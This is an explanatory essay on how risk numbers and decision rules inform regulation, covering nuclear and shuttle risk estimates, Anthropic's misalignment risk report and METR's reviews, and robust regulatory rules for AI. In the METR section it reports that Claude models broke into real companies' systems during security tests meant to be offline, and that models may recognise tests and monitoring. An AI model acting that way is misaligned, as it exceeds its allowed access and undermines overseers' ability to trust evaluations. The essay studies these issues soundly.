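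In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the Commission on Rasmussen's work. It approved of the trees and wanted regulators to use them more. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because the data were poor and shared causes of failure were difficult to deal with. It also thought the executive summary described the study poorly and was easy to misuse. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall estimate of risk as reliable.

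Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation, and about half the core melted. American power reactors had run for a combined total of only some hundreds of years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, even 500 reactor-years would bring only a 2.5% chance of a melted core, although one accident cannot settle the true rate. The study was more useful for identifying the sources of risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's trees correctly pointed to small leaks and human error as bigger contributors.

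Regulators gradually did what Lewis's group had recommended. In 1988 the Commission asked operators to search every plant for weak points. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using probabilistic analysis more widely, to complement its existing engineering rules. Under guidance from 1998, an operator who uses such analysis to justify changing a plant has to estimate how much the change would add to the chance of core damage. The operator must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, in case the estimate is wrong.

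The number misled people when it was used as a total to compare with the risk from meteorites. Regulators have used the trees behind it for decades, because errors that make the total badly wrong can leave the ranking of risks intact. If every failure rate in a plant is three times too low, for example, the estimate of overall risk is badly wrong, but the analysis still identifies the weakest part.

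### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers had much less support for their estimate of shuttle risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, compared estimates in an appendix to its report. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

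This could be compared with a safety officer's count of 121 failures in about 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 24. He thought that better parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA answered that a shuttle carried people, so its chance of success had to be very close to 1. But this requirement is no evidence that a crewed rocket meets it.

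Managers also misread the warnings they had. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. In one case the gas burned a third of the way through a seal, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seal to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it was meant to carry without cracking. Such a bridge has no safety margin, because something is happening that its builders do not understand.

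Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The managers' figure implied about a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights. The engineers' figure implied a 22% chance, almost 900 times as high. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

This is the clearest case of a misleading number. The engineers and the launch records already pointed to a risk hundreds of times higher than the official figure, so the managers did not need better mathematics. The official figure gave people a reason not to ask about the risk.

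### Anthropic's case and METR's review

An AI company that wants to argue that its models are safe has no equivalent of 2,900 earlier launches. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers that its Claude models might pose, including misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It rates the risk from misalignment as "low" on the basis of eight claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms. The report gives these likelihoods in words rather than numbers, which avoids false precision but means that nobody can check the rating by multiplying the probabilities.

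METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on evidence that the models were not yet capable enough to make a catastrophe likely, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

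They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

As in Bostrom's model, the more often dangerous systems fail a test, the more reassuring a pass should be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. If only one in ten misaligned models passed the company's tests, a pass would lower that chance to about 2%. If eight in ten passed, the chance would fall only to 17%.

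Anthropic has acknowledged part of this problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company accepts its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and may understand how people monitor them. That could undermine several claims at once. For example, the claim about unnoticed misalignment combines four lines of evidence, and Anthropic rates the danger as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each. Together they support "very unlikely" if they can fail separately. But if models behave well because they recognise tests, the good record of earlier models and the good results of the latest ones could both be misleading.

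Some of Anthropic's assumptions have already failed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to a gap in the classifiers that automatically block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic didn't notice the gap for eleven months, and then raised an earlier risk rating.

In separate incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such cases but missed a batch containing a fourth, which staff discovered while assembling material to share with METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The first search was itself a flawed safety check, and preparing to share material with an outside organisation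 helped expose the flaw.

The evidence that METR's reviewers trusted most, the models' limited ability, will also weaken with each new model, whereas the cosmic-ray argument is as good today as it was in 1999. ai.rud.is notes that models now do so well on Anthropic's best tests of research ability that the tests are no longer informative. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

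METR only partly meets Kent's demand for experts with no stake. It sells no models, but it needs the company's permission to conduct a review. For the October review it saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

For its work in November, METR had far more access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors.

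So far, METR's review supports Anthropic's rating for the models of July 2026 but gives little reason to extend it to later ones. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, doubts that outsiders can properly audit such claims yet. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that others could test. Lewis's group could check Rasmussen's fault trees and identify the weak branches, but with AI, outsiders can do this only for the evidence that companies let them see.

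## How the decision rule changes the answer

A government that distrusts its probabilities can try a decision rule that relies on them less. Nearly all the models so far maximise expected utility. Other rules can lead to different choices from the same table of outcomes, and some need no probabilities. But somebody still has to decide which options and possibilities to include, and that decision can determine the answer just as a probability would.

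### Tiny probabilities of enormous values

Maximising expected utility can lead to strange choices when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous value. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named and Bostrom developed, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magic to give him 10¹⁷ extra days of happy life. Suppose the passer-by thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that this is true. The offer is then worth 100 days in expectation, which is more than the wallet is worth to him, so by this rule he should hand it over. A low enough probability would justify refusing, but the stranger could then promise more days. The passer-by is therefore safe only if the probability he assigns shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows.

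Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach a similar problem by small steps. In their example, the devil offers a series of trades to someone with one certain year left to live. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting any of them by 0.1%. The last column of the table gives each gamble's score under the θ = 2 function from the growth models, applied here to years of life instead of consumption.

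| Trades accepted | Years | Chance of getting them | Expected years | Expected utility at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 10 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 998 ÷ 10 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 997 | 0.9960 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 9,960 | 0.9959 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ | about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ | almost 0 |

Anyone who maximises expected years accepts all 50,000 trades and almost certainly dies that night. Someone with θ = 2 does best to stop after the third trade. But they would refuse the fourth however many years the devil added to it, because 1,000 years already has 99.9% of the highest possible value.

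Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three flaws. Under a reckless theory, any certain benefit, however good, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, a tiny extra risk is sometimes not worth taking, however large the possible gain. A theory with the third flaw allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Expected utility theory is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

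An economist who chooses θ is therefore also choosing between recklessness and timidity. At θ = 1 utility has no limit and the planner is reckless, while any θ above 1 makes the planner timid. On a reckless theory, even the smallest chance of an infinite reward is better than any finite certainty. On a timid theory, the best action today can depend on events in remote places and times. If the value of happy lives has a limit, for example, the value of adding more depends on how many there have already been. Someone who is unsure which theory is right, and maximises expected utility across both, will act recklessly if they give the reckless theory any credence at all.

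Some philosophers would round very small probabilities down to zero. A summary of Petra Kosonen's work notes that this protects people from Pascal's mugging. But somebody has to choose the cutoff, and the advice can then depend on whether projects are assessed separately or together. In Bostrom's 2013 example, a project lowers existential risk by one in 100 million. A government with a cutoff of one in a million would ignore that project. It would also ignore a thousand like it if it assessed them one at a time, although together they would lower the risk by one in 100,000.

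Most of the argument about AI concerns much larger probabilities than those in Pascal's mugging. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is thousands of times larger than one in a million, so someone can reject Pascal's mugging and still take the risk from AI seriously. The problem of tiny probabilities matters more for particle colliders and for claims about how much a single donation or research project lowers the risk from AI.

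### Losses without a limit

Expected utility can also break down when losses have no limit. Weitzman (2009) proved a result of this kind, the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The theorem concerns the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future. The dollar would be worth most after a disaster that left people poor. If the probability of disasters does not fall fast enough as they get worse, the dollar's expected value is infinite.

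To see how this happens in a simplified version, suppose a disaster could halve consumption one or more times. At θ = 2, each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. In the thin-tailed case, the chance of one halving is 10%, and each additional halving makes the disaster a tenth as likely. In the fat-tailed case, the chance of n halvings is 1% divided by n³. The last two columns show the chance of each disaster multiplied by the value of an extra dollar after it.

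| Halvings | Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 3% | 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 million | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.1 trillion | 0.00000001 | 1.4 million |

The thin-tailed products for all possible disasters add up to about 0.67, and stopping at the tenth halving gives almost the same total. The fat-tailed products eventually grow without limit. Their total is about 16 after ten halvings, 1.9 million after twenty, and infinite with no cutoff. With a tail this fat, the total would be infinite at any θ above zero.

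Weitzman argues that limited experience tends to produce fat tails. People can learn how often moderate changes happen, but they rarely observe extreme ones, so their estimates of the extremes depend mostly on prior guesses. He puts the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%, based on 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide and an allowance for gases that warming would release. He calls these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

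When the total is infinite, the rule gives useless advice. It implies that society should give up almost everything today to pass on one secure dollar, and it cannot rank two policies that both leave an infinite expected loss. To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a price on the extinction of civilisation, much as government agencies put a price on a life, but the advice then depends heavily on that price.

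Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, accepts that cost-benefit analysis fails under the theorem's assumptions, but calls these "limited conditions" on the uncertainty and on risk aversion. In the example, the conditions are that the tail is fat and that a dollar becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero. If something guaranteed everyone a thousandth of today's consumption, the fat-tailed total would be about 61 instead of infinite. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that gives extinction a finite score, as the Launch/Wait table does. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the formal version. Even if Nordhaus is right, a simulation that leaves out the most extreme cases may leave out most of the expected loss.

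### Planning for the worst

Maximin avoids probabilities by choosing the option with the best worst outcome. In the Launch/Wait example, the worst outcome is 0 for launching and 3 for waiting, so under maximin the government should wait. This holds whether the danger is 70% or one in a billion, and even if a safe launch were worth 10 million points instead of 10. If the government can learn first, the worst outcome of doing so is 5, so it should learn first.

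The philosopher Stephen Gardiner agrees that nobody should use maximin for every decision. Following John Rawls, he would keep it for when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could suffer something unacceptable under the other options. He adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic. In growth models with θ = 2, people who are already rich care little about extra consumption, so the condition about gains roughly holds. It fails if AI could double lifespans, because waiting would then mean losing something people value a great deal.

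Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that strict precaution forbids every choice, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. He too would allow maximin in some cases, such as when the worst case is terrible, its probability is unknown, and preventing it does not cost too much. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) likewise treats a regulation as both reducing risks and creating new harms.

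In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that a rule against any activity that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, also rules out bans that might cause one. For example, the rule would forbid AI, but it would also forbid a ban on AI, because the ban could leave people without a tool they needed to stop an engineered pandemic, or start a war over enforcement.

Maximin has the same problem. Suppose the Launch/Wait table had a third column for a world in which only the new technology can prevent some other disaster. Waiting would score 0 there, and launching already scores 0 if the technology is dangerous. Both options would then have a worst score of 0, so maximin would give no reason to prefer either.

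Supporters of precaution can reply that the evidence for one danger is far better than the evidence for the other. This may well be true, but the reply relies on comparing probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic also relies on judgments of probability, because people usually call an outcome unrealistic when they think it is too unlikely to worry about.

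### Regret and the option nobody chooses

Another rule, minimax regret, chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, define a regulator's regret as the difference between what the regulator would have achieved with complete information and what they actually achieved. They show that a regulator who follows this rule and cares only about consumers would cap a monopolist's price.

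Suppose the government in the Launch/Wait example can also ban the technology permanently. Banning scores 9 if the technology is dangerous, because it removes a threat that waiting leaves in place. It scores 0 if the technology is benign, because humanity loses the benefits forever. The government's regret in each column is the best score in that column minus the score of the option it chose.

| Option | Score if dangerous | Score if benign | Largest regret without Ban | Largest regret with Ban |
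|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Wait | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Ban | 9 | 0 | not available | 10 |

Minimax regret selects launching when the only other option is waiting. Adding a ban makes it select waiting, even though the scores for launching and waiting do not change and the rule does not select the ban itself. The ban raises the best score in the dangerous column from 6 to 9, which increases the regret from launching if the technology proves dangerous. The largest regret from waiting stays the same because it comes from the benign column, where the best score is unchanged.

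Under expected utility, adding an option can only make the decision-maker switch to that option. With all three options available, the government should launch if the danger is below about 53% and ban the technology if the danger is higher. Minimax regret therefore leads to the one option that is never best under expected utility.

This gives a lot of power to whoever controls the list. An official who wants to wait can add a ban that nobody intends to impose. One who wants to launch can remove the ban as unrealistic, or keep it and add a crash programme that scores 13 if the technology is benign and −3 if it is dangerous. With the crash programme added, the largest regrets are 9 for launching, 10 for waiting, 12 for the crash programme and 13 for the ban, so the rule favours launching again. Either official can defend an addition as making the list more complete.

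A regulator may still have a good reason to use the rule, because the other available options matter if the public will compare the result with the best the regulator could have done. The lists above also lack an option that does well in both columns. Learning first scores 5 if the technology is dangerous and 9 if it is benign, and when added to any of the lists it has the smallest maximum regret. A government can therefore test a recommendation by adding and removing unattractive options, and should be suspicious if the advice changes.

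### Looking for where a policy fails

Deep uncertainty describes situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for such situations. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails to meet some minimum goal. They then revise the policy and test it again.

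Suppose the government wants an expected score of at least 6, and its advisers put the danger anywhere from 5% to 60%. Launching meets the goal only if the danger is 40% or less. Waiting never meets it within this range, and learning first always does. The analysts then find that if the test missed half of all dangerous technologies, learning first would fail if the danger were above about 43%. The policy's weak point is therefore the test, and the government might do better to pay for a more reliable one than to keep arguing over whether the danger is 10% or 30%.

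The result still depends on the choice of goal and advisers. If the goal were 4 instead of 6, launching would meet it across the advisers' whole range. If an additional adviser put the danger at 80%, learning first would no longer meet the original goal across the whole range, even with a perfect test.

### A promise that must hold in every case

Gan applies a stricter standard to AI. A rule must meet two requirements under every possibility that the regulator cannot rule out. It must cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, and it must not delay any stage of AI development by more than 12 months, since a rival might otherwise take the lead. The regulator is uncertain about how much protection a month of safety research provides.

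The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan measures the productivity of safety research relative to a "fitted" value. At that value, a month of research at the lab's usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger.

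The final system needs a lot of protection. Without any safety research its hazard rate would be 2.82 a month, high enough to make catastrophe 94% likely within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492, or just under 5%. Safety research must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes 5.8 halvings. If the lab put all its computing power into safety at the fitted productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole job 17.2 months. The lab has at most 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. The lowest productivity at which both promises could hold is therefore

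17.2/30 = 0.57 of the fitted value.

If productivity is below that level, no rule can provide both guarantees. A regulator who thinks productivity might be half the fitted value therefore has to relax one of them.

A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough either, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore proposes a plan in which the lab does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. Gan leaves open whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69. More productive research makes a given plan safer, so the regulator needs to check it only at the lowest productivity that remains possible.

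At the fitted research productivity, the plan leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If productivity is only 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk, and the risk at full speed would be higher than 75%. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years, and they get no services for the first 30 months.

The promise allows much more risk than the 8% suggests. If the monthly risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The plan does better because its monthly risk stays below the ceiling until the very end.

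### Where Gan's scale comes from

The scale of all these results comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Its forecasters describe themselves as highly uncertain and give a few numbers "for the sake of example", including the 18 months, the 75% risk, and a fall in risk to about 40% if outside assessors enforced limits. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. That productivity is the fitted value, so 0.57 is a fraction of a number derived from an illustrative example.

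The table uses Gan's formulas and keeps the ceiling at 0.0492, but changes the 40%.

| Risk after a 12-month pause | Later danger removed by a month of research | Shortest time to meet the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in Gan | 8.3% | 17.2 months |
| 50% | 5.8% | 21.7 months |
| 60% | 3.6% | 31.5 months |

If the AI Futures Project had written 60% instead of 40%, the lab could not have kept both promises even at the fitted productivity, because it has only 30 months. Gan's method sets the ceiling at the level that uses up exactly a year of delay, so the ceiling would then be looser. The two promises would be compatible again, but the regulator would be promising less.

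The plan also assumes that safety research on early systems protects later ones. If half of the knowledge from that research stopped being useful by the end of the period, the plan would require productivity of about 1.07, slightly more than the fitted value.

Whether the ceiling reduces risk can depend on a technical choice. Suppose safety research is half as productive as the fitted value. If the AI systems are as dangerous as before, the risk at full speed rises to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%. Gan also tries adjusting the systems' danger so that the risk at full speed stays at 75%. The same ceiling then raises the risk to 81.6%. Because safety research is less productive, the lab must develop more slowly to stay under the ceiling, and the smaller monthly risks add up over a longer period. In both versions, the lab misses the 12-month deadline under the ceiling.

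Gan compares ceilings with rules that fix a lab's activities, such as a pause or a minimum share of computing power for safety. Under a ceiling, weaker research lengthens the delay, to 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Under a fixed rule, weaker research raises the risk and leaves the dates unchanged. If the research did nothing, minimum shares for safety and customers would raise the risk by about five percentage points, because the lab would spend longer operating dangerous systems without making them safer. While the productivity of research is uncertain, a regulator can make either the dates or the monthly risk predictable, but not both.

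### When the developer knows more than the regulator

In Gan's scenario, the lab follows the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who does not know what a firm has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. The firm can learn about its technology by expanding it, which is irreversible, or by waiting. The regulator sees only public evidence and adjusts a cap on the technology's scale as new evidence arrives. They prove that such a cap can give the best possible worst-case result, whatever the firm learns and however much it discounts the harm.

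Suppose the firm and society each gain 10 from success, but society loses 20 from failure while the firm loses only 10. If the chance of failure is 20% based on public evidence, society can expect to gain 4, and the regulator lets the firm expand. The firm then privately discovers that the chance of failure is 60%. It now expects to lose 2 by expanding, so it holds back, which spares society an expected loss of 8. The firm is always at least as willing to expand as society should be, so the regulator only has to stop it from expanding too fast and has no reason to push it forward when it wants to slow down.

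Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2025), shows that the worst case can be arbitrarily bad without regulation of this kind. It also shows that, if the technology has finitely many possible scales, the cap is the only such policy that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

However, the regulator finds the right cap by maximising expected value using their own probabilities. In the example, if the chance of failure is 40%, society should expect to lose 2 from expansion, so the regulator should forbid it, even though the firm would still expect to gain 2. A regulator who wrongly put the chance at 20% would allow the expansion, and the firm would go ahead. The guarantee therefore protects the public from the regulator's ignorance about the firm, but not from a bad estimate of the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level of the cap,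 and who should set it, to democratic debate.

### Who decides what is ruled out?

Robust rules mostly move the modeller's discretion to a different choice. In Gan's scenario, the important choice is the lowest productivity the regulator still considers possible.

| Lowest productivity considered possible | Can the regulator make both promises? | Cost to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | none low enough to help |
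| 0.69 | yes | 13% |
| 1 | yes | 4.1% |

AI companies have an obvious interest in defending the bottom row. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with those of a few years earlier. Gan calls this a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator can rely on. Someone who wants to stop AI development has the opposite interest, and can insist that a productivity of 0.5 remains possible.

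Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can show that weak research is impossible. A regulator can only judge it too unlikely to plan for, and one who ignores possibilities below 10% may reach a different row from one who ignores those below 1%. The rule therefore still depends on a probability, and the cutoff becomes unusually important. Expected utility would give a 5% chance of weak research a weight of 5%, whereas a guarantee gives it full weight if the cutoff is below 5% and no weight if the cutoff is above 5%.

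Even so, a regulator may find this choice easier to defend than an estimate of p(doom), which combines guesses about technology, politics and how people will respond to warnings. Researchers could test how much a month of safety work reduces particular failures in today's AI systems, and the regulator could publish the result it requires in advance. The main difficulty would be showing that the same protection carries over to much more capable systems.

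## Does formal analysis correct opinions or justify them?

Formal methods have a good record of correcting human judgement, but nearly all of that record comes from problems where somebody eventually learned the right answer, and existential risk offers no such check. The evidence that people use analysis to justify what they already think is more mixed. People read data more accurately when it supports their views, and promoters of large projects tend to produce forecasts that favour building. But researchers still dispute whether scientists adjust their statistical models to fit their politics.

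### Simple formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions of, for example, a patient's diagnosis or a student's success with those of a formula or fixed rule. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the researchers counted, the formula did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and the expert in 6 to 16%.

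Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, asked in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) how crude a formula could be and still predict better than human judgement. One of his methods was to put every predictor on the same scale and add them up with equal weights. The table shows how closely each kind of prediction correlated with the outcome, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

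| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases, tested on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in every row. They also beat the fitted weights in two rows, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. A formula also gives the same file the same score every time, whereas an admissions committee may judge it differently when tired.

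A government could gain from that consistency by weighing lives and benefits the same way for every technology. But somebody still has to choose the predictors and know whether each one is a good or bad sign. Admissions officers know that good grades are a good sign because they have watched thousands of students graduate. Nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligence. In Gan's model, for example, the same ceiling on monthly risk lowers the total risk under one assumption and raises it under another.

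Breaking an estimate into parts, as Carlsmith did with his six steps, also helps in some conditions. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested this in *Judgmental decomposition* (1994), in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Estimating the parts and multiplying them improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about, but often reduced it for other quantities. The risk of an AI catastrophe looks like the kind of estimate that splitting improves, but these experiments asked for quantities that the researchers could look up, not the probability of an unprecedented event.

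Training can also make probability estimates more accurate. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues describe a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments in which some participants were given a tutorial lasting less than an hour. It taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The trained forecasters' accuracy scores were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters.

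Some of these methods depend on feedback more than others. Fitted weights need past outcomes, and the tournament forecasters could see their scores as questions closed. A person can use equal weights, split an estimate or take a tutorial without any feedback. But researchers had to compare judgments with the right answers to learn that these techniques work, and that splitting an estimate sometimes makes it less accurate. They cannot make that comparison for extinction, so anyone who uses the techniques there assumes that the benefit carries over.

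People may also make less extreme forecasts when they expect to be scored. In the persuasion tournament, strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Fear of an embarrassing result may have moderated their short-range forecasts, although they may simply have thought the danger was further off.

### Reading the numbers you want to see

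According to the well-known theory of motivated numeracy, when a question divides people politically, those with the best mathematical skills use them to defend their own side. The theory implies that the people who build decision models could be more biased because they are good with numbers.

The evidence comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), in which the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a puzzle. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) reproduces a typical version, with made-up figures on gun control. The last column shows the calculation that participants had to do themselves.

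| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The percentages show that gun control decreases crime, but a hasty reader sees that 223 is more than 107 and concludes the opposite. Kahan and colleagues swapped the labels for half of the participants, so that the correct answer favoured gun control for some and opposed it for others. Participants were more likely to find the correct answer when it matched their politics, by 45 percentage points among the most numerate and 25 points among the least numerate.

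Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. More numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, an answer that suited their politics helped the less numerate half by 19 points and the more numerate half by 2. This is the opposite of the original pattern, though the difference could be due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce Kahan's result. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results.

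Skill with numbers therefore probably doesn't make people more biased, but it doesn't reduce the bias either. In the 2023 experiment, participants were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side, and the gap was about the same at every level of skill.

Those participants spent about eleven minutes on the task. A modeller may spend months, which leaves far more time to catch mistakes but also more freedom to decide when to stop looking. In a randomised experiment, applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation were almost 20% more likely to notice a coding error when it produced a result they did not expect. An economist could likewise miss a mistake, without meaning to mislead anyone, because the resulting threshold looked about right.

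### The same data, 1,253 estimates

Modellers can also make dozens of defensible choices, and different modellers make different ones. To measure how much this matters, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care (*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*).

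The teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter showed a statistically significant fall in support, 17% showed a significant rise, and the rest showed no significant change. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and concluded in 12 that the data could not test it.

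The organisers had removed some of the usual reasons to distort a result. They promised coauthorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, and each team submitted its plan before running its models. Researchers' characteristics, including their skill and their views on immigration, explained at most 1.2% of the variation. When Breznau and colleagues added 107 recorded features of the analyses and the teams, 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained. Variation also occurs outside survey research. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (2023) describes a project in which 70 teams analysed the same brain scans and no two prepared the data in the same way.

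Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses at once. They could choose between measures of immigration and among six measures of support, from jobs to housing, so some of the spread in their results came from answering different questions. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) welcome the advice to define hypotheses carefully, but say they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, not to find the best possible test. Decision modellers are in much the same situation, because "Should we launch?" is at least as vague as the question about immigration, and two modellers can easily turn it into different calculations.

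### Did the researchers' politics matter after all?

Breznau later returned to the same data with the economist George Borjas and reached a different conclusion. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) argue that the earlier analysis hid the effect of politics by holding the teams' modelling choices constant. If researchers' views affect results through those choices, controlling for the choices removes that effect. Similarly, if rich children do better in exams partly because they go to better schools, comparing only children at the same school hides part of the effect of wealth.

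They sorted 71 teams by their members' answers, given before the analysis, on whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. After adjusting for academic discipline, experience and team size, they found that the typical estimate was at the 16th percentile for anti-immigration teams and the 63rd for pro-immigration teams, a difference in the direction each side would presumably prefer. Five choices accounted for 68% of this gap. One was whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by the yearly flow of migrants. Researchers who reviewed the designs without seeing the results gave lower average marks to the teams at both extremes than to the moderates.

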